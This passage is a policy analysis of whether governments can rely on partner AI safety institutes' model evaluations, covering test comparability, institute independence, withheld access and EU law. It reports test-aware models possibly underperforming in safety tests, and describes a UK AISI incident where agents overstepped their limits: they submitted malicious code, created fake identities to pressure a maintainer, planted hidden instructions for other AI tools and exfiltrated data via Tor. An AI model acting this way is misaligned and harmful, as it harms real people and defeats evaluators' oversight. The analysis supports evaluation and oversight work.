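The Network's ten members turned some of these lessons into guidance in July 2026. The Network's *Best Practice* builds on draft guidance from NIST and covers automated tests that someone else has already written, such as multiple-choice questions or open answers that an AI model grades. Its main recommendations for anyone comparing results are:

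- Use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, and check AI graders against human marks on a representative sample.
- Standardise prompts and settings only as far as the purpose requires. An institute that wants to know the most a model can do may need a different prompt for each model.
- Tune prompts on one set of tasks and report scores from another.
- Record the host, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the way the scores were combined.
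- Report a margin of error.

The advice on tuning could make small tests harder to compare. Its suggested starting point is to use 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. With a 40-task suite like Cybench, that leaves 8 to 12 tasks for the final score. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be between 15 and 19 points, compared with 8 points for all 40 tasks. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks matters more. Two institutes should agree on how to split a small suite before they start, or noise could hide a real difference between models.

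Members did not settle whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, which items an institute with little money should run first, or how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when its output does not mention the test. They plan to work on agents next.

The document would not by itself let one institute reuse another's result. It defines comparability as comparison across models, versions or points in time, not between institutes, and it has no rule for accepting a partner's score. It also excludes the interpretation of results, safeguard testing, expert assessment and studies of how much a model helps people. It formally excludes agents too, although many of the practices apply to them. The excluded tests need the most specialists, and a smaller government would most like to leave them to a partner.

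The guidance could help a great deal with automated question sets, because an institute that followed it would have records that let a partner rerun the test or recheck the grading. But relying on a partner's results saves the least on these tests. The UK AI Security Institute expects agreement on methods to make evaluations more comparable. This is plausible but unproven, because the Network has not published an exercise in which two institutes follow the guidance and compare scores.

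### Common methods and independent ones

When two institutes use the same method, their scores are easy to compare, but any mistake in the method affects both. If all three institutes in the pilot had used Singapore's original GSM8K code, they would probably have agreed on a score of about 90% and had no reason to look for the fault in it. They found the fault because they had written their software separately. In the hacking exercise, the teams used a version of Cybench that the US centre had built, so a fault in it could have affected every team's result.

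The Network's advice on faulty copies of a model has a subtler version of the same problem. The Network advises evaluators to check that early results broadly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a badly configured model. But if an institute looks for errors only when its result is unusual, its results will tend to drift towards the published figure, even when that figure is wrong. It should also check some results that match.

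Once a test is public, developers may train later models on it, deliberately or not, and the score then stops predicting how a model will do on new problems. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada argues that only withholding a large proportion of the tasks will substantially reduce this risk, and that institutes in the Network are well placed to hold them. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, it was probably trained on the public ones. But a government cannot tell whether the private tasks are realistic, badly worded or too easy unless it can read them.

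The Canadian institute suggests that evaluators who cannot release a dataset should describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps provide artificial examples. Vetted governments might receive more. It also warns that rigid standards can encourage developers to game the tests. These are reasons to share the grading rules and reporting format while letting each institute keep some of its own tasks and elicitation methods.

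Two institutes with different private tasks can still compare results through a model that both can test. If the partner reports scores for a new model and an older, publicly available one, the receiving institute can run the older model on its own tasks and see how far its score differs from the partner's. In the pilot, the American SQuAD2.0 score was 9.4 points above the British one for the same model. If US AISI reported 80 for another model, a first guess at the British result would be about 71.

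That guess assumes that the American prompts would help both models equally, and they may not. Testing several older models would show how much the difference varies. If it stays between 8 and 10 points, the conversion is reasonable, but if it ranges from 0 to 15, the two tests measure different things and the government should not convert the score. The institutes would have to repeat these tests whenever either changed its tasks or prompts.

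### Models that recognise a test

None of this helps if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In the Network's exercise on agents, models sometimes seemed to recognise it. In one task, the agent was told to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number. It did so, but described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. Across the 156 tasks in English, there were at least two such cases for one model and five for the other, or 1% to 3% of tasks. These figures count only cases where the model's text showed awareness of being tested.

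A model that recognises a test can look more dangerous than it would be with real users, if it complies with harmful requests because it thinks nothing is real, or safer, if it deliberately underperforms. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, points to signs that some models are beginning to underperform in safety tests. The digest is a second-hand summary and gives no rate that a government could use to adjust a score.

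Two institutes can get different scores because one built a more convincing test environment. In the agents exercise, some of the simulated tools did not work like the real ones. For instance, a mock search tool for GitHub, the software platform, did not accept a common type of search. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, partly because these give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. But if both institutes use the same unconvincing tools, their scores may agree but both be wrong.

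A government should ask its partner how often the model mentioned being tested and whether its behaviour changed when it did. It should also ask the partner to rerun a few tasks without the obvious clues that they are tests. If the score changes by more than it usually varies between runs, the original result is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use. An unchanged score is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the new version as a test too, without saying so.

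## Judging whether to trust the partner's evaluation

Logs, protocols and task lists let a government compare two institutes' results, but only if the partner tested carefully and hands over complete records. A government that cannot repeat a test therefore has to judge the partner as well as the score. It should ask separately whether the partner is competent, is independent of the developer and of its own government's industrial aims, shares everything it finds, and will keep the same priorities, because an institute can do well on one question and badly on another.

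### Is the partner competent?

Staff numbers are easy to check but are a poor measure of quality. UK AISI had more than three times the staff of the American centre in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which would put the centre at about 30 people. But the centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, and many people regard its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

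A partner's record of finding weaknesses is evidence of how good its evaluations are. Transformer reported that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre, CAISI. CAISI may have found others, because companies choose which findings to credit and it may report its own through classified channels. In 2025, it found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI acknowledged. But a foreign government can use only the findings that reach it, and the British record of those is much stronger.

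A competent tester also admits when its tests have become too easy. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test, which simulates a company's network and took five months to build. One took just over five hours, and models solved the test the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. UK AISI candidly called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", but until it builds a harder test, it cannot tell a partner how much further these models could go. The simulated network also had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show whether the models could beat a well-guarded one.

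### The British incident of July 2026

The most detailed evidence on UK AISI's competence is its own account of a failure, the *Incident Report* it published in August 2026. According to the report, staff were comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network that an agent must break into, with a new one. They tested seven models over 122 runs, giving them open internet access and switching off the developers' cyber misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

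In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, but he or she refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI coding tools to pick up. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

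Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, misbehaving in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates may not carry over to other tests, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity.

UK AISI's own choices contributed. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no system for monitoring the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. In some runs, staff had set up the prompt wrongly, which led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its permitted scope. Agents also broke the rules in some correctly configured runs.

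For a relying government, the faulty prompt matters as much as the attacks because it distorts the measurement. A model given wrong information about its task will probably score too low. Later agents also found and used public instructions that one agent had left for reusing its accounts and files, so their runs had help that earlier ones lacked. A government that received only the scores would not have known about any of this.

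The response counts in the institute's favour. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, reviewed all 122, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and published their own mistakes. UK AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, whose scope was not yet settled. The institute is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, so a government that holds earlier British results should ask what the audit found.

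Outsiders cannot judge the American centre in the same way. It stopped publishing model assessments in June, so the lack of known incidents there is weak evidence that its practices are better.

### Is it independent of the developer?

UK AISI's *Early lessons* argues that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. A relying government can check for such conflicts by looking at who holds shares in the developers, where staff come from and go to, and what the developers give the partner's government.

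British officials have close ties to the companies they test. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, according to The New York Times. Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The government is also setting up a biosecurity laboratory, for which OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits to use their models (Eastern Eye, *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*).

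None of this shows that anyone softened a British finding, and the laboratory is separate from UK AISI. The field is so small that an institute could hardly find enough experts without hiring from developers. A government should ask whether the institute's staff must declare their shareholdings and whether they stay out of tests of their former employers' models.

An institute's dependence on voluntary access is harder to deal with. It gives the institute a reason to avoid annoying the companies. The best sign of independence is a published finding that a developer would have preferred to keep quiet. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, The New York Times reported, and its August account named Mythos 5 as the source of most of the trouble.

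Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a few weeks later, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro. Nothing shows that the two events are connected. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. But an institute in that position could still fear that publishing unwelcome findings will lose it access to the next model.

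### Is it independent of its own government's aims?

A government that tests companies whose success it promotes has a motive to find fewer problems, or to publish them late or not at all. A reassuring American result about an American model therefore deserves more scrutiny than an alarming one. The reverse is true of American tests of Chinese models, because alarming results would suit Washington's commercial interests.

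The American government has also acted against an American developer. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June 2026 export control directive against the company, but the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between the president's advisers and several business leaders (Transformer). Collin Burns, the director who lost the job within days in April, was a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House reportedly removed him partly because of its hostility to the company. A foreign government should therefore consider possible bias against a particular company as well as bias in favour of the industry.

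In August 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden (2026), a Democrat. Wyden was mainly concerned about census and economic data and did not mention AI tests.

Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry now that its staff report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Others argue that the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money. The worry is reasonable, but the critics gave no example of an altered result.

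Britain has less to protect, since its only major developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. But UK AISI, according to its website, is part of the science department, so it too answers to ministers who want AI companies to invest. Reid describes a British strategy of acting as an "honest broker" between the big AI powers. This gives ministers some reason to keep the tests credible, because a reputation for favouring developers would ruin the strategy.

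### Does it pass on everything it found?

In the 2024 reports, the two institutes stated that UK AISI was withholding its biology findings. Readers therefore knew that a result existed and could ask for it. If an institute leaves out a domain without comment, readers cannot tell whether it found nothing, found something alarming or never tested that domain.

In June 2026, White House officials told the American centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the president's new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies, so a foreign government cannot assume from the lack of a published report that the Americans found nothing.

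As a civilian agency, the centre had been able to share its findings with outside researchers. Analysts thought this would probably stop if security agencies gained more control. Close intelligence allies might then receive more through classified channels, while other countries would probably receive less.

A partner may also leave something out in good faith because the developer's confidentiality terms require it. Its contract may even stop it from disclosing the omission.

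A report's wording can leave readers unsure whether the partner has shared all its results. UK AISI said in December that the two OpenAI models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared" (The Straits Times). It probably meant that its tests had not reached the models' limits, but a reader could also think it was withholding some results.

A government relying on a partner's evaluation can ask for a list of every test, marked as shared, withheld or not run, with the reason for each gap. Such a list reveals little sensitive information, and a partner that cannot share a result can often still confirm that it exists. The government should also ask whether the developer or a security agency reviewed the report and removed anything. If the partner will not say whether it tested a domain, it is safest to treat that domain as untested.

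### Will its priorities stay the same?

Both governments changed their institute's mission when they renamed it in 2025. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the American mandate as refocused on national security, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes a continuing move away from safety.

The institutes' names have changed more than what they test. UK AISI's test subjects for 2024 (chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous behaviour, weak safeguards and effects on society) overlap heavily with its work in 2026, and the American centre still covers biology and cyber. NIST's consortium of outside companies and universities also dropped "Safety" from its name, but it has a task group on bias and limitations in generative tools.

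A government that relied on either institute for cyber or biological testing would have lost little in 2025, but one that cared more about effects on society would have had to check whether the institute was still studying them.

Changes in who controls the American tests matter more. The centre has no permanent director, and no law defines its duties. In 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, with the task of keeping the United States dominant in AI. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy.

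In September, prominent organisations from the left and the right asked the administration to release its unpublished AI security framework, warning that a lack of accountability would "likely lead to a loss of public trust", according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The NSA's threshold for early access is secret too, so officials could raise it without allies knowing. Fewer models would then cross it, and an ally might wrongly conclude that new models had become less dangerous.

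RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to request information and evaluate models rest on published articles of the AI Act. The EU could still change its rules, but its partners would see the change.

UK AISI has been more stable so far. It has remained in place through two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party, and in October the government announced another £120 million for it. But stability can also be a drawback. Thurnherr warns that a strategy becomes harder to correct once an institute has shared it with several others, and Zero Energy shows how quickly a test can become too easy. A government that relies on a partner's evaluations should want the partner to update its tests and give notice when it does.

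### Errors that a relying government cannot see

Even a competent, independent and open partner makes mistakes, and a government that receives only the finished report inherits them without knowing. This is the most serious objection to reliance, and recent cases support it. Singapore's faulty scoring code in the 2024 pilot came to light because two other institutes had run the same test. UK AISI seems to have found its faulty prompts because an agent's use of Tor set off an alarm and staff then read the transcripts. Without the alarm, it might have passed on scores from those runs in good faith.

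Supporters of reliance reply that a government can check its partner without repeating the whole evaluation. The table lists four ways to do so and what the American and British institutes are publicly known to have done.

| Check | What it could catch | Known US–UK use |
|---|---|---|
| Staff exchange: a specialist works inside the partner for months | Careless habits, pressure from ministers or developers, weak elicitation | The 2024 memorandum proposed exploring exchanges, but none is known |
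| Observers: visitors watch one evaluation from planning to report | Shortcuts, and findings that disappear between the test and the report | None known |
| Shared transcripts: the partner hands over the full record of each run | Faulty prompts, broken tools, cheating, wrong grades | Yes, in the 2024 pilot with Llama 3.1 405B, a public model |
| Spot-check: the relying government re-runs a small sample of tests | Scoring faults, differences in the model version | Only a near equivalent, when both ran the same benchmarks in that pilot |

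In public, the two institutes, the closest partners in the field, have shared transcripts only for an easy test of a model that anyone could download, though they may have done more in private.

Reading transcripts probably gives the most evidence for the least effort. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that an agent can appear to have solved a task correctly and still have made a huge mistake, which only the full set of steps would reveal. The British incident suggests roughly how many transcripts a partner would need to read. Ten of the 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, so someone who read 20 transcripts chosen at random would have had about an 85% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. The reader would still have had to recognise what the agent was doing.

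Similar arithmetic applies to a spot-check. If a fault affects a share f of the questions, the chance that a random sample of n questions includes at least one of them is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after debugging, so the fault affected at least 6.3% of the questions. A sample of 20 questions would have included an affected one about 73% of the time, and a sample of 50 about 96%. A checker would have needed its own scoring software, because Singapore's code would have repeated the fault. It would also have needed to look into each mismatch, since models sometimes answer differently on a second attempt.

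A spot-check cannot reveal a test that the partner ran but left out of its report. Only people inside the partner's institute could notice the omission, which is the main argument for staff exchanges and observers despite their cost. Both are hard to arrange for the most sensitive subjects, because a visitor would need security clearance and the developer's consent. Even then, the visitor might not be free to tell their own government what they learned.

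### American doubts about foreign testers

The developers' home country also has to trust the foreign institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that, according to Politico's sources, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

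The official's reason was the companies' nationality, not any weakness in British testing. The request was also for American officials to test first, but a foreign institute that has to wait for them may receive a model too late to test it properly before release.

Washington could have made a better case by citing the British incident less than two months earlier, in which agents running on American models used a foreign government's computers to target real people. It could also have pointed out that a leak of British findings might help America's rivals. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents in their own tests, so the British incident is a better argument for stricter containment everywhere than for excluding foreign testers.

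On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). That month, British AI minister Kanishka Narayan said UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

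The Americans would also gain from British testing, because UK AISI has found many weaknesses in American models. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to be able to do what UK AISI does. American observers at British tests of American models could check the containment and see the findings first-hand. Britain could reasonably ask for the same access to American tests, whose results it now has to take largely on trust.

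## Deciding what a government must be able to test itself

Governments that want to test AI models themselves, even when a trusted partner already does, often appeal to sovereignty, which covers four separate worries: that a partner will not test for risks particular to one country, that ministers cannot answer to their public for a test someone else ran, that an institute which stops testing loses the skill, and that a partner may stop sharing. The US government gave grounds for the last worry in 2026, when it cut foreigners off from two American models and later asked developers to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had finished with them.

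### Risks that only one country has

A partner tests for the dangers its own government worries about. The Network's exercise in ten languages showed that a safeguard score can depend on the reader's language and copyright law. Infrastructure is harder to leave to a partner, because only the national government can reach the systems that contain the weaknesses. In two British pilots, frontier AI helped find and deal with more than a thousand vulnerabilities in public services, according to a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reproduced in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. A partner's test of a model would not have found those vulnerabilities, and few governments would want even an ally to have a list of them.

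Mills (2026) reports in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* that an OpenAI agent got into government files in Australia linked to an old data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A British or American test of the model probably would not have included that portal.

Even a national test may not resemble the nation's networks. UK AISI had help from the American security firm SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in building Zero Energy, the simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into. The network was small and had no cloud identity provider, although most organisations now rely on one, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The NCSC still told British organisations to revisit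 their risk assessments, but its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

Any government could have given the same advice after reading the published result, but the British gained some time by running the test themselves. Prime Minister Andy Burnham saw the findings before he spoke about AI on the Monday, a day before UK AISI published them (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*), and the NCSC had its advice ready.

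Most of these national risks arise when people use a released model in a particular language, legal system or network. A government can test for them after release, using the access any customer can buy. These risks give a government good reason to have its own testers, but little reason to repeat a partner's pre-deployment evaluation.

### Answering to one's own public

If a minister relies on a foreign test, the national parliament can question the minister but cannot summon the testers. British politicians could seek answers from their own government in September 2026, after newspapers reported that Anthropic had not given its Mythos 5.1 model to UK AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). UK AISI wrote to Parliament about the model, stressing that it was in "daily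 conversation" with developers, including Anthropic, and still had its long-standing arrangements to test their models.

National testing gives a parliament less control than this suggests, though. Also in September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date in the parliamentary recess. In January, an MP had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A foreign parliament would learn more from a partner that listed every test it ran than the UK Parliament learned from UK AISI.

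The public can fairly demand that a minister be able to explain why the evidence was good enough. This requires officials who understand the test, but they need not have run it.

### How quickly testing skill goes out of date

UK AISI's staff had expected the Zero Energy test to stay useful for months, but it immediately proved too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed it every time, but the next two OpenAI models to take it, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed. A test can therefore go from too hard to too easy within one generation of models, so an institute that stopped testing for a year would probably have to replace most of its hardest tests before resuming.

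Running a test is much cheaper than designing one. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five-hour figure in the headlines comes from a run much faster than the median. Zero Energy took five months of expert work to design, so a partner that shared it would let a small institute run it for a few hundred dollars a time without repeating that work. The institute would learn to run the test and read its transcripts, but not how to build a new one.

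An institute that loses access to models may also lose staff. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit UK AISI with drawing technical staff into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Early access to the newest models is probably part of the attraction. They also point out that doing fewer pre-release evaluations would free staff for other work, such as setting requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. An institute with less access could therefore keep its skills if it gave its staff equally demanding work.

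### What happened to foreign access in 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department banned people who were not US nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the ban came after an Amazon researcher reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive passed the report to officials, which triggered the ban. Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, and said the weakness also affected models that had been on sale for months.

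Britain had already tested both models. Four days after the ban, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The institute presumably lost access on 12 June, when everybody else did, but it kept what it had learned from testing them.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A British engineer at a listed American company could therefore use the model, but the British government could not unless Washington had put it on the list. The same day, OpenAI said it would preview its new model to partners the US government had approved,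 after a request from the administration (Fortune (2026)). Commerce lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first major model that a developer had withheld from UK AISI before launch.

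The American limit does not fully explain the decision. Ticong points out that UK AISI tested Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations after a US review. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

The EU was further behind. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but did not get Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which cites Bloomberg.

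Politico broke the story of the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 September and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico described a request. A developer would be legally free to refuse a request, but might not have felt able to with export controls only three months in the past.

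The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied for the change. The next day, Narayan said Britain had worked "to retain access" to unreleased models and was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on the Telegraph's report.

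Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, on 24 September and 11 October, not how long testers went without models. By 11 October, testers had gone without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days since its release, and longer counting the weeks before release when UK AISI would normally have been testing it.

Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that access returned, since Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. The December results are stronger evidence, because OpenAI said UK AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from before its mid-November release. They provide no evidence about Anthropic, because UK AISI had not yet run Zero Energy on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

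### What Britain would have known if the Americans went first

The request would have made Britain depend on American testing without choosing to. As Stan describes it, Britain would have had to wait for the American tests, with no promise of seeing the results.

| Stage | Britain's possible sources | What they would have told Britain |
|---|---|---|
| While US agencies test | Its own results on older models | How capable the new model is at least likely to be |
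| After the US review, before release | US agencies, if they chose to share, and its own tests, if the developer left time | Anything from a full picture to nothing |
| After a public release | Its own tests of the product on sale, and the developer's published account | What ordinary users can do, with safeguards switched on |
| After a release to US organisations only | The developer's published account, and whatever Washington passed on | What the Americans were willing to disclose |

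Results on older models can be a very poor guide to what newer ones can do. A government that judged GPT-6 Astra by GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have badly underestimated Astra.

The value of British tests would depend on how much time was left for them. If US agencies used 20 of the 30 days that the American executive order allows them to ask for, and the developer then launched on schedule, UK AISI would have ten days. Based on its early timings, the institute could run its question sets in that time but would probably have to skip red teaming, where a second tester adds the most.

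American results might have filled the gap, through the 2024 memorandum or Five Eyes channels. But neither guaranteed that Britain would get them, and the American centre had stopped publishing its assessments. Outsiders could not have known whether Britain was receiving a good deal in secret or very little.

Every country that relies on British results would have waited too, so it also depends on Washington's decisions about UK AISI.

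### The American case for going first, and the replies

The senior official who cited the companies' nationality to Politico also said that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. Security is a better argument than nationality. A model that is good at finding software faults gives whoever has it first a chance to repair them, and some of the repairs would be to American software that allies also use. A head start of a few days would do Britain little harm, but if it lasted until the launch, British officials would have to defend their networks against a model they had never tested and that attackers could already be using.

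Fear of theft is a weaker reason to keep British testers away from models. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, the main risk of theft is at the companies, and excluding British testers does not reduce it much.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that Washington might go further because it increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes with early access to American models can therefore look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and said any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain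 might get software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", by which he meant its regulation of online speech. If officials in Washington share that view, Britain could lose access because of a dispute unrelated to testing, which UK AISI could not prevent by improving its work.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic or Washington. Its Cabinet Office said that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and pointed out that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. If the policy really was that the Americans tested every new model first, as the official said, then UK AISI had tested Astra after them but still before release, and the dispute may have been mostly about how long British testers had to wait.

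Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. This is the strongest reply because it appeals to American interests. If models go only to the smaller institute, testers will find fewer of their faults. British testers' record on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models supports him, at least in the findings the companies have published.

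Events since October fit Brundage's view better than McBride's, because Washington backed down within weeks. But McBride's two-year period has barely started, and Narayan conceded that access to another country's technology may not be permanent. Chatham House called the administration's approach to controlling powerful models volatile. An ally should plan for that volatility, because the same officials who restored access in October had limited it in September.

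### What the law permits

The European Union has a legal power to test models, which Britain lacks. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is meeting its obligations, if the information the Office has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Mills reports that the Commission can require source code, model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and access to hosting infrastructure, and that a developer must remove technical restrictions that obstruct an evaluation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mills dates these rules to 2 August 2025, when developers' duties began, but the Commission's power to enforce them started a year later.

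The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing if they have the right expertise, are independent of AI developers and can work objectively. Nationality is not a criterion, so British specialists could in principle qualify. UK AISI itself might well refuse, because it relies on developers' goodwill for access to models and could lose that goodwill by acting for a regulator that can fine the developers.

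The Act has no rule that lets the AI Office accept a foreign government's evaluation of a general-purpose model in place of its own. But for high-risk systems that an outside body must assess, such as some biometric systems, Article 39 lets the EU authorise testing bodies in countries with which it has an agreement. A foreign evaluation of a general-purpose model can still serve as evidence. The AI Office could ask the developer for a copy, though the developer might object that it had promised a foreign institute confidentiality. The Act's panel of scientific experts could also use a published result to alert the office to a risk. However, a thorough foreign report could make it harder for the AI Office to justify its own compliance test, because the office can run one only when its information is insufficient. Its power to investigate systemic risks has no such condition.

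These powers generally don't extend beyond the EU market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission would probably have struggled to demand it. ENISA got Mythos 5 by negotiating, and Article 92 gives the agency no power to demand a model.

Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation would require frontier developers operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents. Parliament had not passed it by 11 November. Mills mentions no rule on foreign evaluations and reports that Australia has not specified which testing methods would satisfy the evaluation requirement. If the final text counts an allied government's institute as an independent evaluator, a developer could satisfy that requirement with a British test. Otherwise it might need to have its model tested again, even if Australian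 officials thought the British result was sound.

UK AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. When an MP asked in 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute which depends on developers' voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require such testing for models on sale in Britain, but it would not easily reach a model offered only to Americans, as Mythos 5.1 was.

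UK AISI makes no statutory decisions, so it can give a partner's findings whatever weight it likes, but a regulator has less freedom. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the High Court in London overturned a planning refusal because the minister had in effect let another minister's objection decide the case. A regulator that automatically followed a foreign institute's finding would risk having its decision overturned for the same reason. It can lawfully rely on the finding if its officials read it, consider what it leaves out and reach their own conclusion. Recognition, which removes that review, would normally need legislation.

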